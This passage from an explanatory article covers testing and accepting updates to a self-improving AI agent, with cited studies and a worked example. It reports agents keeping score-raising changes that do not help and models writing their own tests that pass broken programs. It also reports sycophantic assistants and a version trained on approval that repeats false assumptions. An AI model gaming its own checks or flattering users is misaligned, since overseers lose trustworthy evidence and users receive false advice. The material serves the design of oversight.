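The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, which they aren't if one editor makes all the comparisons, because her taste affects every one. Under Lee's correction, a correlation of 0.001 between any two verdicts raises the number of comparisons needed from 196 to 244, and above about 0.005 no number is enough. The institute should therefore spread the comparisons over many editors and questions.

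If its editors can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing, the institute has time for seven tests for a 60% win rate or one for 55%. It can save time by testing several small changes together. By the comparison formula, two successive 55% improvements produce a version that beats the original about 60% of the time. Testing them together takes 196 comparisons instead of the 1,570 needed to test them separately, but the institute may then accept a harmful change along with a helpful one.

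### What repeated testing does

Suppose the agent proposes 20 versions, of which four would win 60% of comparisons and 16 are no better than the current one. If the institute accepts any version that wins more than half of 196 comparisons, it will accept the four good ones and about eight others. If it requires a statistically significant win, it will accept about three of the good ones, with a one-in-three chance of accepting at least one of the others. Checking the results ten times during a test, and stopping at the first significant one, raises the error rate from 5% to about 19%.

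*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what happens when small models revise their own instructions and keep every change that raises their score. When no large improvement was available, the models accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them did not help on fresh questions. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

PACE is a test that a team can stop at any time. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of it on the new version in each comparison, ignoring ties. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it, and the team accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

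ZayxShawn used PACE on questions with checkable answers, where most improvements were large. Memo comparisons need smaller bets. If each bet is half the current stake, a win and a loss together leave only 75% of it, and the stake shrinks in the long run even at a true win rate of 60%. At the same win rate, betting a fifth each time would take the stake from 1 to 20 after about 150 comparisons on average.

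When a team reuses a test, later versions can also adapt to it. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran 200-round experiments in which a language model revised a program that classifies forest cover. Under common acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Their method, REUSE, tells the model only whether each change was accepted, and requires stronger evidence as rounds and acceptances add up. It accepted no false improvements and reached nearly the same final accuracy as the best alternatives.

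This strictness would add a lot of work for human judges. Under the REUSE formula, detecting a 60% win rate takes about 240 comparisons in the first round and about 860 in the tenth, after three acceptances. The institute can avoid most of this extra work by writing new questions for each test. Reusing old questions would save little, since editors have to read the new version's memos either way.

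Very strict acceptance rules can also stop progress. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several rules over 30 rounds. Two of the rules limited the chance of even one false acceptance. One of these accepted nothing, and the other accepted three changes across all its runs. Their own rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a set margin, here 10 points. On average, 2.78% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 45.59% when the agent kept every change that raised its score.

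Small losses within such a margin can add up. Ten losses of 3 points would each be acceptable but would total 30, so the institute should sometimes compare the newest version with one from several rounds earlier.

### Why the agent must not supply its own test

These rules protect against luck, but they do not help if the test favours the wrong memos. An agent could easily write its own test questions and grade its own answers. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari video games, then spent ten rounds revising both the programs and the tests for them. The researchers measured the finished programs in hidden games where, for example, the game sometimes repeated the previous move.

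All 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their models' own tests, but 15 played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect score on the model's own tests and lost 21–0 in the hidden games. A model that misunderstands a game can build the same misunderstanding into its tests, so this can happen without cheating.

Guo and colleagues report that weaker models often found a useful strategy and then overwrote it while their tests kept passing. Stronger models were more stable, but their tests still did not match the real conditions. The evidence for greater stability is mixed. In one comparison on the game Breakout, GPT-5.5's programs ended 9.5 points below their peak, while MiniMax-M2.7's ended 2.3 below, but MiniMax-M2.7's programs scored much lower and so had fewer points to lose.

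Rules about the agent's tests did not solve the problem. One rule let models change their tests only to make them stricter, and another required each program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models ended with worse Breakout programs than with no rule.

The researchers' solution, SEAL, adds an outside check:

1. The developers fix a set of hidden games, separate from the agent's tests and from the final evaluation.
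2. The current program and the proposed one both play them.
3. SEAL accepts the new program unless its score is clearly lower, by more than a set allowance.
4. After a rejection, the old program and its tests both return.
5. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change.

With SEAL, all six models ended with better Breakout programs, and Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. On three other games, SEAL improved the result in nine of 12 cases and tied in two. When the agent also saw the hidden scores after a rejection, five of the six models did worse on Breakout and none did better, although with only three runs per model, these differences could be partly due to chance.

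Much of the benefit came from restoring the old program when a change failed. When four models made equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. Restoring the old program whenever a change failed the agent's own tests gave an average of 13.9. SEAL can make mistakes because its hidden games are only a sample. It once accepted a program whose score on those games had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its real performance had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8.

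SEAL's check is a program, but the institute can apply the same rules to human judgments. It should write the test questions itself and keep the questions, verdicts and editors' comments away from the agent until the institute has decided whether the new version is better. It can then retire the questions and train the agent on the comments.

### Keeping the old version and measuring the verifier

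Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, require a person to approve a change before it goes live unless the developers have both kept the old version and measured how well the verifier agrees with a trusted reference.

In experiments with an airline service agent, restoring a saved copy of the agent's instructions brought back its original behaviour. When a model had to write an undo without seeing the old instructions, the outcome differed from the original on 16 percentage points more tasks than normal variation would explain. For the memo agent, a saved copy has to include the weights, instructions, memory, tools and code, since a change to any of them can change the memos.

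Restoring a saved copy of the agent does not undo what the agent has already done, or return an editor's taste to what it was before. Three accepted changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live. The average success rate hardly moved, because about as many tasks improved as got worse. The institute should therefore record which version wrote each memo, so that it can send corrections.

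A verifier can fail without any visible error. Wang and Qi tested their company's model judge, which was supposed to give lower scores to training data dominated by a few tasks. It gave one dataset a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, no matter how unbalanced they made it. They recommend removing the property a judge is meant to assess and checking whether the score changes.

Agreement is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0. The institute should also count how often the judge approves bad work. If the judge rejects all of 59 bad memos, the institute can be 95% confident that it approves fewer than 5% of such memos. Memos that repeat the same mistake would count as one case.

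Wang and Qi require human approval for weight changes, even when the old weights are available, because the judge that checks these changes is the same kind that failed. The institute could let a judge whose accuracy has been measured well approve small changes to instructions, but people should decide whether to accept any version trained on suspect feedback.

### Checks for misled or altered judges

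Human approval helps only if the people can see what went wrong. Five checks cover different failures, and none covers them all.

**Raters who have not used the agent.** In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same assistant to discuss policy or improve emails. When a simulated user pushed wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary one. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

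Neither study tested outside raters, so the support for using them is indirect. Outside raters can detect changes in regular users' taste and flattery that works only on the person who asked the question, but they will miss errors that persuade everyone. They also stop being outsiders once they have read enough of the agent's memos, so the institute needs to replace them regularly.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met their needs. Two hundred people then tried the assistants.

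| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share of decisions that people regretted | 64% | 23% |

A team that asked only for immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two assistants. The outcome in this test was a fact about a product, but the effects of a congestion charge take years to appear. The institute could instead test the agent on past decisions, giving it only the sources available at the time and telling editors how each decision turned out before they judge the agent's work. It should choose decisions more recent than the model's training data, which may otherwise include the results.

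Raters who know the outcome detect false reassurance and concealed risks, but they miss harms that have not yet appeared and can penalize sound advice that turned out badly by chance. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait but adds the simulator's errors. Liang and colleagues keep the agent's answers out of the simulation, so the agent cannot earn a better rating by distorting the predicted outcome.

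**Tasks with planted errors.** The institute can plant a false assumption in a question, or a misdescribed study among the sources, and see whether the agent repeats the error. The checker knows where to look, so a persuasive memo is unlikely to hide it. This test misses kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and an agent that learns to recognise these tasks may be careful only on them.

**Fixed reference judgments.** Before the agent is put to use, experienced editors can agree on verdicts for a set of memo pairs. The institute then includes some of these pairs in later tests without marking them. If editors used to match 84% of the verdicts and now match 74 out of 100, their standard has probably changed. The check cannot reveal faults that first appear in new memos, and it preserves any mistakes in the original verdicts.

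An expert with a veto can block a release over a fault that no test measures and that she cannot yet explain. OpenAI's testers had no veto. After a veto, the institute should look for the cause and add a test for it. Experts still miss faults that do not show in the finished memo, and they may object to a style just because it is new. To learn how often they object for that reason, the institute can sometimes give the expert memos from the current version and tell her they came from a new one.

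### One version of the memo agent

Suppose the institute runs version 7 and is considering version 8, which has a new instruction file on how to structure memos and new weights trained partly on councillors' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a small trial, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up rises from 71% to 80%. The institute leaves this figure out of its decision because version 8 was trained to increase it. It sets the following conditions before testing begins.

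| Check | Condition for acceptance | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside editors compare 196 pairs on fresh questions | At least 113 wins for version 8 | 118 wins (60%) | 131 |
| The same editors judge 50 reference pairs | At least 37 matches with the agreed verdicts | 41 matches | 33 |
| Both versions attempt 80 tasks with planted errors | Strong evidence that repeated errors rise by less than 10 points | Up from 10 tasks to 22 (15 points) | 13 |
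| Editors compare memos on 30 past decisions, knowing the outcomes | At least 10 wins for version 8 | 13 wins | 25 |
| A transport economist reads 20 memos, including the highest-scoring | No veto | No veto | 7 |

Version 8 meets four of the five conditions but fails the third, and chance is unlikely to explain the failure. Version 8 alone repeated the planted error on 16 of the tasks, and version 7 alone did so on four. If the two versions were equally likely to repeat the error, a split at least this bad for version 8 would occur about 0.6% of the time.

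These results can all be true at once. Outside editors can prefer version 8's memos because they are clearer, without noticing that they contain more false claims. The economist could have missed those claims for the same reason. The hindsight test was too small to settle the matter, since 13 wins out of 30 are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 27% to 61%. The institute should not decide by counting how many of the five checks favor each version, because only the planted-error test had known right answers.

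The institute rejects version 8 because it would become the parent of later versions, and further training on councillors' approval could make the fault more common. If only one real question in 20 contains such an error, the rise would spoil fewer than one memo in 100, and the others might be better. But rejecting version 8 only causes a delay, because version 7 still works.

Editors then read the 16 memos and find that in 13 the agent accepted a false assumption in the councillor's question. This suggests that the training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem, so the institute builds version 9 from version 7's weights and the new instruction file. It also writes new questions and new planted errors. Because this is the second attempt to replace version 7, the institute raises the requirement to 115 wins. This keeps the chance of accepting a version that is only as good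 as version 7, in either attempt, below about 3%.

Version 9 wins 117 of 196 comparisons. It repeats 10 of the 80 planted errors, while version 7 repeats 11, and the two versions' results differ on nine tasks. The true rate of repeating errors is therefore unlikely to have risen by more than 5 percentage points. Version 9 also meets the other conditions, so the institute accepts it. The institute saves a complete copy of version 7 and gives version 9 to a tenth of the councillors for the first month.

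Each of the two decisions took 209 hours. The institute has 1,000 hours a year for testing, enough for four such decisions, so it should first screen out weak candidates with a calibrated model judge.
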